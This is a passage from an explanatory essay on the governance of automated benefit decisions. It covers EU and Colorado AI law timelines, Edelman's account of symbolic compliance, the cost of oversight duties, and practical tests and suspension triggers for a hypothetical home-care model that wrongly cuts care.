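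The home-care agency could make its entry more useful by adding the latest measured error rate, the name of the office that can override a result, instructions for appeals, and the date of and reason for the last suspension. A recipient or a journalist could check most of these.

### What the EU, Colorado and federal law require now

The EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI, and Colorado has replaced its law before it ever took effect.

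| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado's duties for automated decisions |
| 2 December 2027 | EU high-risk rules for listed uses, including public benefits, credit and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | EU high-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final EU deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities use, including older ones |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, sets the EU dates. It delays the AI Act's duties on human oversight and fundamental-rights impact assessments. But the Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments left most transparency duties in force from August 2026. The data protection rules on automated decisions also still apply.

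The high-risk rules apply to a system already in use before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly or, for public authorities, once the 2030 deadline arrives. A European agency that launched the home-care model in 2026 and left it unchanged could run it for almost four years before the rules applied. This spares agencies from rebuilding working systems, but gives vendors a reason to delay major improvements.

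The European Union kept one useful check on providers that decide a listed system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. They must still register the system and document the decision, although the registration entry is now shorter. Regulators can ask to see the assessment.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent such discrimination.

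The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes a new law covering automated decisions about public benefits, health care, jobs, housing and credit. People must be told when they are dealing with an automated system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, receive a plain description of the system's role. They can correct false data and request meaningful human review. Vendors must tell deployers about material updates, and both must keep records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give offenders 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the law also voids contract terms that make one party pay for another's discriminatory use of the technology.

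These rights would help Mrs Hall correct an answer, but would do less to reveal that group B suffers more wrong cuts than group A, because no individual complaint contains that comparison. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cautioned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start date.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. Congress could override these laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill.

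### How oversight becomes a formality

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how an organisation can appear to comply with a law without changing its practices, even if nobody lies. Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures, which were visible and often easier than changing whom they promoted. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another until the law seemed to require them. Judges then began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to define the law that governed them. Edelman and colleagues studied about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such measures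 over that period.

AI rules leave similar room for interpretation, since someone has to decide what "principal basis" or "when appropriate" means. Suppose the home-care agency appoints an AI committee, which asks the vendor to draft an impact assessment and then approves it. The agency truthfully reports that all its systems have assessments, and other states copy the template. A judge who sees the committee, the assessment and the appeals line may conclude that recipients have enough protection, even though no one has lied and the model still makes 300 wrong cuts.

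Edelman thought such measures sometimes had substance. A grievance office with independent staff and the power to reverse decisions can change a great deal. The gaps that FedScoop found don't prove that federal oversight is symbolic, because the fields show only whether an agency has done the paperwork. To learn whether the practices protect anyone, a researcher would have to compare errors and harms before and after agencies adopted them.

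### Whether these duties cost too much

Critics argue that the duties cost too much for the protection they provide. Technology companies warned that Colorado's 2024 law would drive business out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. EU legislators delayed their rules partly because technical standards were late and compliance was costing more than expected. Vought likewise tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements".

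Delay can also hurt the people the rules are meant to protect. If the home-care model makes 200 fewer wrong cuts a year than the nurses would, a six-month assessment leaves 100 more people with wrong cuts. At $4,000 each, they lose $400,000 in total. Small agencies pay much the same fixed costs as large ones to protect far fewer people. If Edelman was right about how organisations respond to rules, some of that spending produces only paperwork.

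These objections hardly apply to monitoring, which doesn't delay a launch, though they are good objections to long assessments that change nothing. Suppose a full reassessment at home costs $300. Checking 50 cuts a month would cost $180,000 a year. An update that doubled the share of wrong cuts would add 25 wrong cuts a month. An annual audit might not find the problem until 300 extra people had lost care, while the monthly check would usually find it within two months, after about 50 had. The difference is 250 people and $1 million, enough to pay for more than five years of checks. If bad updates came only once in ten years, the agency would need a smaller sample or a cheaper method.

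The companies' warnings are predictions, and the EU's reasons for delay concern readiness and cost. Neither measures how much harm the duties would prevent. An agency can also reduce the burden by matching its checks to the stakes. A chatbot that gives out office opening hours, for example, needs almost no checking. For the home-care model, a limited pilot with volunteers could let some people benefit while the assessment continues.

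### Telling control from paperwork

The overseer should ask for evidence that would be hard to produce without real control of the model, because a file can be complete even if nobody controls the model.

| What the file contains | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| An impact assessment | Something the agency changed because of it |
| An independent review | A finding that managers disliked, and their response |
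| Monthly monitoring reports | The raw results, and the last investigation they led to |
| A contract requiring notice of updates | Results for the 200 stored cases before and after the latest update |
| No waivers | The systems the agency calls low-risk, and who decided that |
| Very few incident reports | What happened to the last employee who filed one |
| An official with the power to stop the model | A timed drill in which the official stops it without the vendor's help |

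A drill is a fairer test of whether an agency can suspend a system than a count of past suspensions, because an agency that has never suspended one may have had no reason to. The overseer could also plant a fault in a test copy of the model and see how long the agency takes to find it.

The agency should decide in advance what will suspend the model, because on the day its managers will be thinking about the budget and the backlog. Any of these events should be enough:

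- The results for the stored cases change and nobody can explain why.
- Nurses find 13 or more wrong cuts in the monthly sample of 50.
- The agency can't reproduce the calculation behind a cut.
- A recipient suffers serious harm after a cut, and the cause could affect others.
- Wrong cuts in either group exceed the limit in the model's authorisation.
- The agency has too few nurses to review disputed cuts before they take effect.
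- The authorisation expires, or a court finds it invalid.

Suspending a system can also harm people who need care. When a judge barred Arkansas from using its algorithm, almost 2,400 applications piled up. The home-care agency should therefore suspend only the model's cuts at first, letting recipients keep their present hours while the model continues to approve or increase care. If the approvals are unreliable too, nurses should take over those decisions, starting with people who are leaving hospital or have no help at home. Someone who neither sold the model nor manages the care budget should decide when the cuts can resume, and should publish the reasons.
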